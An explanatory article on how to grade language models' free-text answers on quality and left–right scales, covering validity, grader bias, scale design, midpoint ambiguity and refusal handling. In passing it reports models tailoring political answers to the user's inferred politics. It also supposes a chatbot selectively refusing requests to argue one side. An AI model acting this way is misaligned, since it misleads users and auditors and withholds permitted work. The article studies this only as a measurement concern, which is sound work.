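# Grading free-text model answers on continuous quality and ideological scales: validity and grader bias

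## What it means to score a written answer on a continuous scale

Many published claims about language models are based on grades given to their written answers. A researcher puts questions to a model, collects its answers, and has a grader give each one a number, such as 7 out of 10 for helpfulness or 35 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). The grader may be a person (a human rater) or a second language model (a model grader, also called an autograder or "LLM-as-a-judge"). Researchers then use the average scores to claim that one model is more helpful than another, or further to the left. A difference between two averages can come from the models or from the grader, and a reader can't tell which from the averages alone.

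### From one prompt to a claim about a model

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The model writes three paragraphs in favour of a phased rise, mostly about the gains to low-paid workers, with a concession that some small firms may cut hours. The grader receives the answer and a rubric, the written instructions for turning an answer into a score.

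A rubric can be very short. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave model graders tweets by members of the US Congress and asked, "Where does this text stand on the 'left' to 'right' wing scale?" They defined 0 as extremely left and 100 as extremely right, and told the graders to return "NA" for a text with no political content. Suppose a grader with this rubric gives the minimum-wage answer a 38, and the researcher then repeats the exercise with 200 prompts, gets an average of 41, and reports that the model leans left.

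Le Mens and Gallego did the same with senators, taking the average score of 100 tweets from each as that senator's position. Senators choose their own subjects, but a chatbot writes about whatever the researcher asks, so its average depends partly on the choice of prompts and on the rest of the elicitation, meaning the conditions under which the model produced its answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put identical survey questions to models after telling them that the user was liberal or conservative. Depending on the model, answers under the two descriptions differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compares this kind of shift to interviewer effects in survey research, where people answer differently depending on who seems to be asking.

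Quality scoring follows the same steps. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about where statisticians chose to reinforce aircraft in the Second World War. Its rubric runs from 1 (completely off-topic) to 10 (deep understanding). An answer that says only "the areas with the least bullet holes" earns about a 3, because it is correct but leaves out the reasoning. An answer that explains why the undamaged areas mattered (aircraft hit there often did not come back to be counted) earns a 9 or 10. Averaging such scores over many questions leads to a claim that model A answers open questions better than model B.

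Whoever writes the rubric first has to decide what the axis means. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes this as the step from a loose background concept to a systematised one, against which researchers can then design and check the instrument. "Left" is a loose concept. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) breaks political leaning in US news into economic policy, social and cultural values, government authority, group-based equality and partisan cues, and a text can easily be left on one of these and right on another. Le Mens and Gallego instead gave the 597 people who rated their tweets no definition of left or right.

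### Why free text, and why a number

Earlier work mostly avoided graders by using questionnaires. The most popular was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 papers that gave the test to language models and found that 10 used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four replies. Without such prompts, even the most compliant of the ten models they tested failed to give a usable reply to about a quarter of the propositions.

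They then asked two of the models to write out an opinion and take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in prose; Mistral 7B did so on 23. No proposition moved the other way. Those models are old, but Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found differences when they ran both formats on seven newer open-weight models. The scores had a correlation of .58 and fell on the same side of the midpoint in 70.6% of cases. Prose seems like the better guide to what users see, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot multiple-choice questions. OpenAI gave much the same reason for building its test from open-ended prompts, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025).

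Free-text answers also have drawbacks. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues list dependence on automated grading among the limits of their study. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, agree that questionnaires mislead, but they avoid annotating open answers because they consider it too error-prone. They instead measure the probability a model assigns to each of a fixed set of ready-made replies. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the fixed-choice format to limit cost, because its design needs millions of responses. The opinions a model expresses in free text can also be unstable. Röttger and colleagues found that changing the prompt template turned agreement into disagreement on 10 propositions for Mistral and 13 for GPT-3.5, so they recommend claims about specific settings over claims about a model's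 values in general.

A continuous score records how far left or right an answer is, which a label of "left" or "right" does not. Suppose one model's answers all score between 40 and 49 and another's all score between 5 and 15. If every score below 50 is labeled "left", both models are 100% left, while two nearly identical answers at 49 and 51 get opposite labels. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that many properties of text are matters of degree. For example, a speech is seldom just simple or just complex.

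Cuts also make results depend more on who is grading. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three model graders score the same answers and asked how far loaded wording shifted the stance. Switching to a single grader changed the estimated shifts by only 0.09 points on average. But the share of cases in which the wording *reversed* the model's side ran from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the grader. The likely reason is that many answers sit near the midpoint, where a trivial difference in score is enough to change sides. (A number can of course suggest more precision than the judgement behind it. Licht and colleagues found that model graders pile their scores on a few favourite values.)

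### A better end, or two poles

On quality scales such as helpfulness, accuracy and coherence, everyone agrees which end is better, even if they disagree about where a given answer falls. A left–right scale has no agreed better end, and for many purposes the middle matters most, which is the part people dispute.

A score of 50 might mean the position of the median voter, the midpoint between two parties, an even-handed summary of the debate, or no position at all. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the replies that had not fitted the questionnaire and found that 63% gave arguments for both sides, 22% argued for one side, and 6% were refusals. A careless rubric would give both the two-sided replies and the refusals a 50. The "NA" option in Le Mens and Gallego's prompt covers texts without political content, but a balanced essay has political content and still needs a score.

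Averages have the same problem. A model that scores 10 on half its prompts and 90 on the other half has a mean of 50, as does a model that scores 50 on every prompt, but it would be odd to call both centrist.

OpenAI's test shows that answers on political subjects can also be scored on a quality scale. A model grader checks each answer for five faults, such as one-sided coverage or political opinions that the answering model presents as its own, and gives a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. This scale has no disputed middle, but a score of 0.1 does not show which way an answer slants. What counts as zero is still a matter of definition, and even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity do not score zero.

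Studies of persona, the stable character that a model's answers express, often need to score answers on more than one scale. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own output and had a model grader score every answer from 1 to 100, once for coherence and once for the strength of a trait, such as a superstitious belief in luck. In one run, the luck score climbed to roughly its maximum while the answers decayed into strings of lucky emojis. The coherence score fell because the model had more or less stopped writing sentences. From the luck score alone, a reader would have concluded only that the model was growing more superstitious.

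### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is how consistent the scores are when the same grader or a different one grades the same answers again. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct, the property the scale is meant to capture. The two are easy to confuse because a consistent grader looks trustworthy.

A grader can be reliable without being valid, because it can repeat the same error on every run. A grader that gives every answer a 50, for example, is perfectly reliable and measures nothing. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 16 model graders for both consistency and bias on the task of choosing the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but the order of presentation strongly influenced their choices. The share of wins for the answer shown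 first differed by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points, respectively, from the even split that an unbiased grader would produce.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measures separately how steady a grader's verdicts are and how strongly they respond when the construct itself changes. At a matched level of steadiness, graders scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responsiveness. A reliability coefficient may not describe the grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), one standard coefficient was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no grading error, so its value came almost entirely from the set of answers.

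*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the usual kinds of evidence for validity: whether the test covers the whole construct, whether scores track an outside criterion, and whether they correlate with related measures but not with unrelated ones. Le Mens and Gallego had a good outside criterion for their senators' scores, which was how the senators voted. The best model graders' averages correlated with it above .90.

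Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 language models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and found the familiar pattern of highest agreement with parties of the left. He then had eight leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. Most of the eight agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. No grader was involved, since both tests used fixed replies. The sample of eight models is small, and part of the change in the size of the scores reflects the move from a four-point scale to yes or no. Still, "this model leans left" was a fair reading of the questionnaire answers but a poor reading of the votes. This fits a view that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes to the measurement theorist Michael Kane, that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score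 and not to the instrument.

### The four parts of a score

To see when grader error matters, write each score as a sum:

observed score = true position + grader severity + interaction of grader and answer + random error

The true position is where the answer stands on the axis. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they use a reference such as the average of many human raters' scores. The true position describes answers given under particular prompts, so a claim about the model in general needs further argument. Severity is the grader's constant tendency to score higher or lower than the reference, which on a left–right axis means a constant shift to one side. Interaction is error that depends on whose answer, or what kind of answer, the grader is scoring. Random error is the remaining error, and it averages out over many answers.

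Now take two models whose answers truly average 50 and 60, and leave random error aside for a moment.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Grader adds 8 to everything | 58 | 68 | 10 |
| Grader adds a further 6 to model A only | 64 | 68 | 4 |

The shift of 8 does not affect the comparison, because both models receive it. The extra 6 points given to model A remove more than half of the gap. If the grader had added an extra 16 points to A instead, the order would have flipped, with A at 74 and B at 68.

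Collecting more answers does not correct this kind of error. Suppose that random error has a standard deviation of 12 points per answer, is independent across answers, and that each model supplies 144 answers. Each model's average then has a standard error of 1 point, and the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.4. The 95% interval around the measured gap of 4 runs from roughly 1.2 to 6.8, which already excludes the true gap of 10. With 14,400 answers per model, the interval narrows to about 3.7 to 4.3, making the researcher very confident in a wrong estimate. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified only if its score rose by at least 15 points, to stay above the run-to-run noise of their grading. That threshold is a sensible guard against random error, but it does not guarantee protection against an interaction that grows as the model's style changes.

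Severity cancels out of a comparison between two models only if the same version of the same grader scores both with the same rubric. If the grader that adds 8 scores model A and an unbiased one scores model B, the result is 58 against 60, and most of the 10-point gap disappears. Severity also doesn't cancel in a claim about a single model. Model A is exactly at the centre, but a score of 58 makes it look right-leaning. Even with the same grader, severity may not cancel near the ends of the scale. Two models at 90 and 100 on a quality axis would get 98 and 100 from the lenient grader, because scores can't go above 100. Dubois and colleagues handle this by adding up the effects on a hidden scale without end points and estimating the cut-points that turn it into scores from 1 to 10. Their statistical model has separate terms for the grader, the graded model, and the pairing of the two.

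In one example with simulated data, human and model graders agree so badly that a standard agreement statistic falls below zero. Nearly all of the disagreement is a difference in severity, meaning that the model graders score consistently lower. Removing this constant shift raises agreement substantially. Poor agreement therefore doesn't always invalidate a comparison between models. A grader that agrees well with people overall can still distort the comparison if its few errors all favour the same model.

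In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, some of which he had given false facts. His model grader flagged any statement that contradicted the truth. When the agents could read one another's messages, the rate of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which he took as evidence that errors were spreading through the team. But agents that see a teammate's mistake also report it ("the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona"), and the grader had counted those reports as errors. When three other model graders separated what an agent asserted from what it reported, the increase of 0.265 became a difference of −0.021, which Rodrigues could not distinguish from zero. He also withdrew the same claim from an earlier version of the study, whose outputs he could no longer re-score.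 The new labels have not yet been checked by humans, and all the results come from a single test set-up, so the size of the distortion may not generalize to other studies. The same problem will arise, however, wherever a rubric reacts to something that one condition produces more of than the other.

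## Choosing the axis, the range and the rubric

The choice of scale can affect the result, because in experiments neither human raters nor model graders consistently give equivalent scores on different scales. The minimum-wage answer in the earlier example scored 38 on a scale from 0 to 100. Converted linearly, that is −1.2 on a scale from −5 to +5 or about 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, but a grader using either of those scales might give a different score.

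Before grading starts, the researcher must choose the range and decide whether the axis has one pole or two, whether graders may use decimals, which points on the scale to describe in words, and whether to ask for one overall score or several.

### One-ended and two-ended axes

A one-ended axis runs from the absence of a property to a great deal of it. Toxicity is one-ended, since a comment can't be less toxic than not toxic at all. A two-ended axis runs between opposites, such as left and right. Some axes could be either. The bottom of a helpfulness scale might mean a useless answer or a harmful one, such as a wrong dose of medicine. Unless the rubric specifies which, graders have to guess, and they may base their guess on the numbers used for the scale.

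Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, reported a survey in which interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but the points were numbered 0 to 10 for some people and −5 to +5 for others. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 scale. With both versions coded from 0 to 10, the mean was 6.4 for the first and 7.3 for the second.

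Their explanation is that people read a 0 beside "not at all successful" as a lack of success, but a −5 as outright failure. The shift was no smaller when students rated their parents, which counts against the alternative that people just dislike giving themselves a negative number. In a third experiment, 22 students read another person's rating of his own health. They guessed that he had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month when he had chosen −4 on the signed scale, and 1.0 times when he had chosen the equivalent 1 on the unsigned scale. The sample is tiny, but the result matters for anyone who publishes scores, because it suggests that the choice of range also affects how readers interpret them.

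The effect varies between studies, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* replicated it with ratings of six politicians, by mail and by telephone. But Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, found the opposite in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain, where more than 3,300 people rated the impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". On the question about people in the world, 82% chose a value below the midpoint of the signed scale, against 71% on the unsigned one. The differences in means were small (0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations) but in the same direction on all five questions. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that minus signs led people to judge more harshly a subject they already saw as bad. They also cite a Pew Research test without negative numbers, in which renumbering a left–right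 question from 0–6 to 1–7 moved answers away from the midpoint and towards the lower end.

Schwarz and colleagues recommend signed numbers for axes that run between two opposites and unsigned numbers for axes that measure the amount of one quality. For a question about defence spending that runs from liberal to conservative, they suggest −3 to +3 rather than 1 to 7. This seems like the right way to show graders what the axis means, but scores from the two scales aren't interchangeable.

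### The same texts on sixteen scales

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee tested whether model graders are also sensitive to the design of the scale. They used four widths, each with and without negative numbers:

| Points | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 to +1 | 1 to 3 |
| 5 | −2 to +2 | 1 to 5 |
| 11 | −5 to +5 | 0 to 10 |
| 21 | −10 to +10 | 0 to 20 |

Each of these eight scales had one version that allowed decimals and one that allowed only whole numbers, making 16 conditions. Five models (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) scored 1,700 sentences from US news for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. They did this both with a zero-shot prompt, which gives the task and the scale but no detailed criteria, and with a rubric.

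To compare scales, the study first converts every raw score r to a number between 0 and 1, where a and b are the lowest and highest scores that the scale allows:

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

It then takes pairs of scales, s and t, that differ in only one respect, and computes two quantities over the N texts:

numerical sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ |z(i,s) − z(i,t)|

semantic sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1[g(z(i,s)) ≠ g(z(i,t))]

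The function g sorts a score into low (below 1/3), middle, or high (above 2/3), and the bracket equals 1 when text i changes category. Suppose a news sentence gets a 2 on the scale from 1 to 5 and a 4 on the scale from 0 to 10. The converted scores are 0.25 and 0.40, so the sentence moves by 0.15 and changes from "left" to "centre".

Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the range and put about a fifth of the texts in a different category. Switching between decimals and whole numbers moved scores by an average of 0.098 and changed the category of 19.2% of texts. Changing the number of points also moved scores by an average of 0.098, and changed the category of 18.2%. Adding or removing negative numbers caused the smallest average shift, 0.085, but changed the category of the most texts, 20.3%, which can happen when many texts score close to a category boundary.

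Some of this is unavoidable, because a grader restricted to whole numbers from 1 to 3 has to round heavily. Switching from decimals to whole numbers moved scores by 0.146 on the 3-point scales. But it still moved them by 0.078 on the 21-point scales, where rounding can account for at most 0.025. The whole-number scales also had words for intermediate points, such as "slight left", which may explain part of the remainder. Chance may explain another part, because the three open models ran at a setting that lets repeated runs differ. The study never had a model score the same texts twice on an unchanged scale, so the 0.10 figure is best read as an upper limit on the effect of scale design alone.

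Chance cannot explain the toxicity results. Between 29% and 40% of comments changed category, depending on which feature of the scale was altered, compared with 13% to 15% of political sentences and 8% to 10% of film reviews. On signed scales with decimals, 47% to 52% of comments landed in the high category, compared with 12% to 22% on the equivalent unsigned scales. Jo and colleagues think the models treated 0 as "not toxic" even where the scale started at −5. A mildly toxic comment might then get a +2, which converts to 0.7 and counts as highly toxic. Something similar happened with the German ladder, but toxicity was the only one-ended axis in Jo and colleagues' study and may differ from the other two in other ways.

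A detailed rubric changed the scores' sensitivity to each feature of the scale by no more than 0.007. The political rubric described left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning evidence for each of the five dimensions already mentioned. If vague criteria caused the scores to drift, this detail should have steadied them. The result suggests that the difficulty is in turning a judgement into a number.

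The choice of model had little effect on sensitivity. It accounted for only 2.6% of the variation in numerical sensitivity and 1.3% in semantic sensitivity, while the task accounted for 29.7% and 58.9%. Qwen3.8 27B was the most sensitive model and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite the least. More reasoning helped slightly. Raising the three open models from their lowest to their highest reasoning level reduced average shifts by 0.006 to 0.016, but for Qwen the share of texts whose category changed with the number of points rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

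The comparison with human labels is harder to interpret. For sentiment, the rank correlation between model scores and human ratings was 0.87 to 0.95. For toxicity it was only 0.24 to 0.38, but those labels record how many people called a comment toxic, so a comment that everyone finds mildly toxic would get the top label. For politics, the study used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives left, centre and right equal weight and equals 1 for perfect agreement, and the results ranged from 0.34 to 0.65. With the same model and prompt, the best and worst of the 16 scales differed by 0.09 to 0.23. The rubric lowered the average macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.51, but the labels give the leaning of the news outlet, so a good grader of sentences should often disagree with them.

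None of this shows that a ranking of language models would change with the scale. People wrote the texts, and numerical sensitivity ignores the direction of each shift, so the 0.10 could just as easily reflect severity or random error as the interaction that would distort a ranking. The study does rule out comparing a score of 0.4 in one paper with 0.5 in another that used a different scale. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to repeat their main analysis on at least one alternative scale. This takes little extra work with a model grader, and the result is much more convincing if model A is still to the left of model B.

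### Points, decimals and labels

More points allow finer distinctions only if graders use them. Licht and colleagues note that model graders tend to choose multiples of 5 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. This probably comes from the training text. In one large training set, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about a million times each. Scores can also cluster on a shorter scale. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the campaign advertisements in one dataset either a 1 or an 8 out of 9. Allowing decimals doesn't solve the problem either, because the graders in the sixteen-scale study still tended to choose whole numbers and the midpoint.

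Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six model graders score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with decimals allowed. Averaged over all tasks, people and models agreed best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10. This order is odd, because 0–100 should have come last if fewer points were simply better. Since decimals made every scale equally fine in principle, the range itself must have changed how people or models graded. The best scale also varied between tasks, so the result is weak support for using 0–5 everywhere. A separate test of the model graders alone is more relevant to free-text answers. Their scores for the same item were consistent across scales on fairly objective tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but much less so on open-ended quality.

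The choice of range can also depend on how models tokenize numbers. Licht and colleagues used 1 to 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens, which complicates any method that computes a score from the probabilities of the possible numbers.

Schwarz and colleagues cite survey research in which scales were more reliable when every point was labelled in words than when only the ends were. For model graders, however, Licht and colleagues found that descriptions of the scale points did not consistently work better than giving the grader five scored examples. Labels are still worth writing because they let a reader see what a 3 was supposed to mean, but the scores still need to be checked.

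### One score or several

A model that favours high taxes and strict immigration rules could get the same middle left–right score as one that is moderate on both. Separate scores for economic and social questions would show the difference.

Sub-scores need a rule for dimensions that an answer never mentions. The political rubric in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* includes a warning that not every text will address every dimension, but it still requires a number for each of the five. An answer that discusses only taxes and is as far left as the scale allows would get 0 on economic policy and, if the grader uses the neutral value for unmentioned dimensions, 0.5 on the other four. The average would be 0.4, which falls in the centre category. The prompt avoids this by telling the grader not to average, and to weight each dimension by how much it affects the text's overall leaning. That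 is sensible, but the grader chooses the weights, and they may differ from one answer to the next.

Alternatively, graders can mark a dimension as absent, and the researcher can combine the rest using weights published in advance. Graders who give several scores at once may also let one overall impression influence all of them (the halo effect, covered in a later section), so five sub-scores can contain much less information than five independent scores.

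### What the middle of a political axis means

The same prompt included an instruction to use the midpoint when evidence of leaning was "absent, balanced, mixed, ambiguous, or unclear". Depending on the scale, the models placed 44% to 67% of the news sentences in the middle category, compared with 19% in the human labels. The models may well have been right about many of them, since a sentence about the weather has no leaning even if a partisan outlet printed it. But a midpoint score doesn't distinguish a balanced sentence from one that has nothing to do with politics.

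A 50 is just as ambiguous for a chatbot's answers. A grader might give it to any of these four replies to the question about the minimum wage:

- The model says that it doesn't take positions on political questions.
- It sets out the case for a rise and the case against, at equal length, and stops there.
- It recommends a small rise, phased in over several years.
- It recommends whatever the median voter wants, according to the polls.

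The first two replies take no stance, but the second has plenty of content and the first has almost none. The third takes a stance that people who want a large rise, or none, will disagree with. A company that wants its chatbot to stay neutral should object to the third reply and not to the second.

The median voter's position need not be the midpoint by any other definition. If 60% of voters want a large rise, the median voter is one of them and agrees with the left-wing party on this question. The median also differs between countries and changes over time, so the same answer could be centrist in one election year and left-leaning in the next. A researcher who defines 50 as the median voter's position has to name the electorate and the date.

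Giving all these replies the same score can make a model's political views appear to shift when they haven't. Suppose a model declines 80 of 100 questions, and its other 20 answers all score 20. With refusals counted as 50, its average is 44. The developer then trains the model to decline only 40 questions, and its 60 answers still all score 20. The average falls to 32, an apparent move of 12 points to the left, though the opinions the model gives are no more left-wing than before.

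The wording at the ends of a scale also affects how many people choose the middle. *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales* describes a survey experiment in which the top of the scale was "given much more power" and the bottom was either "not given any more power" or "given much less power". The "much less power" wording raised the share of midpoint answers by about 10% on both signed and unsigned scales, and reduced the share at the bottom. Presumably, people who wanted no change could choose the bottom when it meant "not given any more power", but had to choose the middle when the bottom meant "given much less power".

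It is safer to have the grader first decide whether the text is political and whether it takes a side, presents several, or declines to answer. The grader then gives a left–right score only to answers that take a side, and reserves the midpoint for moderate positions. Two-sided answers can get a separate score for how evenly they treat the sides, because an essay with five arguments for one side and one for the other is hardly neutral.

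### Refusals as a separate outcome

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) built this separation into a statistical model. They wrote 105 political statements and asked six language models how far they agreed with each. Two were the standard ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, and the other four were versions of these trained to be liberal or conservative. Each model answered every statement 105 times in free text. Mistral Small then graded each answer as one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". It graded only agreement with the statement, not political leaning. Wachter and colleagues considered this a more neutral task, less open to the grader's political bias.

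The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the properties of the questions and the position of the test-takers together. Its first stage concerns avoidance alone:

P(avoid) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the answering model's tendency to avoid, β is the level of θ at which it avoids a given statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates avoiders from non-avoiders. A model one unit above β avoids the statement 73% of the time if α is 1, and 88% of the time if α is 2. The published formula has a minus sign in the denominator, which must be a mistake because it can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

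The second stage uses only the answers that took a position, and estimates a new θ for left–right leaning with the generalised partial credit model. This model gives each step between neighbouring levels of agreement its own threshold. The distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" can therefore be larger than the distance from "disagree" to "agree", and can vary between statements, whereas a simple 1-to-4 coding would treat all steps as equal.

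Standard ChatGPT avoided taking a position in 92.55% of answers and standard Llama in 55.02%. The rates were 0.42% and 1.66% for the liberal and conservative versions of ChatGPT, and 3.54% and 12.56% for those of Llama. Among answers that took a position, both standard models fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less biased than earlier studies claimed.

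The avoidance rates support the complaint that forced-choice tests create opinions that models would not otherwise express, but the conclusion about bias is less well supported. Because ChatGPT avoided answering 92.55% of the time, its measured leaning is based on about 800 of its roughly 11,000 answers, and these may come from an unusual subset of the statements. A model could also fall between the two deliberately slanted versions and still lean noticeably to one side. Both standard models are now very old, and six models run 105 times each are much less varied than 630 separate respondents. Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study and say that the grader's sorting still needs validation.

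The "prefer not to answer" category also had to cover essays that argued both sides, because the four levels of agreement had no neutral option. In the replies that Röttger and colleagues read, two-sided answers were about ten times as common as refusals. A high avoidance rate could therefore come from a model that discusses politics at length without choosing a side, or from one that won't discuss politics at all. Future versions would be better with separate categories for two-sided answers and refusals.

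Most studies can report the share of answers that take a position and, separately, the average leaning of those answers, without fitting a full item response theory model. Item response theory becomes useful when language models avoid taking a position on different statements, because a plain average would then compare one model's views on taxes with another's views on abortion.

Treating refusals as missing can hide bias if a model refuses selectively. For example, a chatbot might decline 40% of requests to argue for a conservative policy but only 5% of requests to argue for a liberal one. If the answers it does give are balanced, the average leaning is zero once the researcher drops the refusals. To catch this, a study has to include matched requests from both sides and report the refusal rate for each.

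## Turning a grader's judgement into a number

A model grader, like any language model, computes a probability for each token (a word, a number or a piece of a word) that could come next, and software then picks one. When the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 100, several numbers usually get some probability. Roe and colleagues give the example of a grader that puts a probability of 0.4 on 75, 0.3 on 80 and 0.2 on 70.

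A researcher can take the grader's most likely score, average its scores from repeated runs, or average all possible scores weighted by their probabilities. In a fourth method, the grader instead picks which of two answers lies further along the axis, and a statistical model is used to estimate each answer's position from many such comparisons.

### A single written number

The usual method is to take the single number the grader writes. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks that number. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the grader in the example returns 75 on every run.

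Always taking the grader's most likely score makes a study easy to repeat, but it does not make the scores accurate. Suppose a grader assigns a probability of 0.51 to a score of 30 and 0.49 to a score of 70. It returns 30 every time, and nothing in the output shows that 70 was almost as likely. If a small change of wording in the answer reverses the two probabilities, the score jumps to 70, although the average of the distribution has only moved from 49.6 to 50.4. The grader can also repeat the same error on every run.

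Scores are repeatable only with an identical copy of the grader. Le Mens and Gallego ran Llama 3 70B at or very near temperature 0, using a compressed copy on a laptop and the full model on a rented server. The compressed copy scored 705 of 899 tweets and the full model scored 773, and each marked the rest as not political.

Clustering on round numbers also means that two answers of different quality often get the same score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how often this happens on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of cases. On a scale from 1 to 99, the share of ties rose to 20%, even though the scale was finer. When the most likely scores tied on the 9-point scale, the probabilities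 still helped identify the better answer, which had the higher probability-weighted average score about 72% of the time.

### Asking and averaging

Single written numbers can nevertheless work very well when a researcher averages them over many texts. The best evidence is the study by Le Mens and Gallego, whose 0 to 100 prompt appeared earlier. They averaged scores over a senator's tweets or the sentences of a party manifesto, not over different models or repeated runs, and reported each model's results separately.

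To check the scores of individual tweets, they compared them with the human ratings mentioned earlier, collected in November 2023. The raters, all US residents, each saw 30 of 900 tweets, without the politician's name. They rated each tweet on a slider that started in the centre and ran from "Extremely left" to "Extremely right", or ticked "Not Applicable". Each tweet got about 20 responses, and its human score was the average of its ratings. The tweets were newer than GPT-4's training data, so the model could not have memorised them.

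The correlation with the human scores was .94 for GPT-4 Turbo, .92 for GPT-4o, .90 for both GPT-4 and the open model MiXtral 8X22B, and .76 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Le Mens and Gallego also compared the models with groups of human raters. GPT-4o predicted one person's rating about as well as the average of seven other people's ratings did, and GPT-4 and MiXtral did about as well as the average of five. Scoring all 900 tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50, compared with £1,626 for the human ratings.

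These correlations slightly overstate the graders' accuracy, because much of the variation is between Democrats and Republicans, which is easy to detect. GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores fell to .68 among Democrats' tweets alone and to .66 among Republicans'. Two chatbots that both write moderate, careful prose probably differ less than the two parties do, so the lower figures seem a better guide to how well a grader would tell them apart.

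The "NA" option for tweets without political content also affects the comparison between models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 469 tweets, GPT-4o 557 and Llama 3.1 8B 893, so each correlation covers a different set of tweets, and a grader that skips the hard cases will look better than one that attempts them. The omissions were still sensible on the whole, since an average of 18.7 people had rated the tweets that GPT-4o scored, compared with 11.6 for those it skipped.

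Le Mens and Gallego tried one way around this. They asked separately how typical a tweet was of the Democratic Party and of the Republican Party, both from 0 to 100, and took the difference. This gave every tweet a position, and the correlations were similar overall and somewhat higher within the parties. But the axis then measures how Republican a text sounds rather than how right-wing it is, which may be a poor fit for a chatbot's answers.

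Scoring 18 British manifestos whole instead of sentence by sentence gave similar overall results for economic policy, worse ones for social policy, and lower correlations within parties. Putting a senator's 100 tweets into one prompt made the results only slightly worse. Le Mens and Gallego suggest that the sentence method may agree better with the human scores simply because the human coders also worked sentence by sentence. If so, part of the agreement comes from sharing a procedure, and a high correlation is weaker evidence that either method is right.

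Averaging over texts also removes some of the error that comes from rounding scores. If a senator's tweets are spread widely over the scale, some scores get rounded up and others down, and the errors roughly cancel. They don't cancel when a model's answers are all alike. Suppose a grader rounds every score to the nearest 5. If one model's answers all belong at 46 and another's all belong at 47, both models average 45. If the answers belong at 47 and 48 instead, the models average 45 and 50. Grading more answers would not correct the averages in either case.

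### Repeated runs

At temperature 1, the software picks each token with the probability the grader gave it. If the researcher discards replies that are not scores, the grader in the first example returns 75 on 44% of runs, 80 on 33% and 70 on 22%. Over many runs, the average approaches about 75.6. Single runs have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the standard error is about 1.6 for an average of five runs and about 0.4 for an average of 100.

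Grading the same answers repeatedly is often a poor use of money, though. Suppose the true scores of a model's answers have a standard deviation of 12 points, the grader adds random error with a standard deviation of 3.7, and there are 144 answers. Grading each answer once gives the model's average a standard error of 1.05. Grading each answer five times lowers it only to 1.01, while grading 720 different answers once each, which takes the same number of gradings, lowers it to 0.47. Repeats are more useful when the score of a particular answer matters, or when a researcher wants to know how noisy the grader is.

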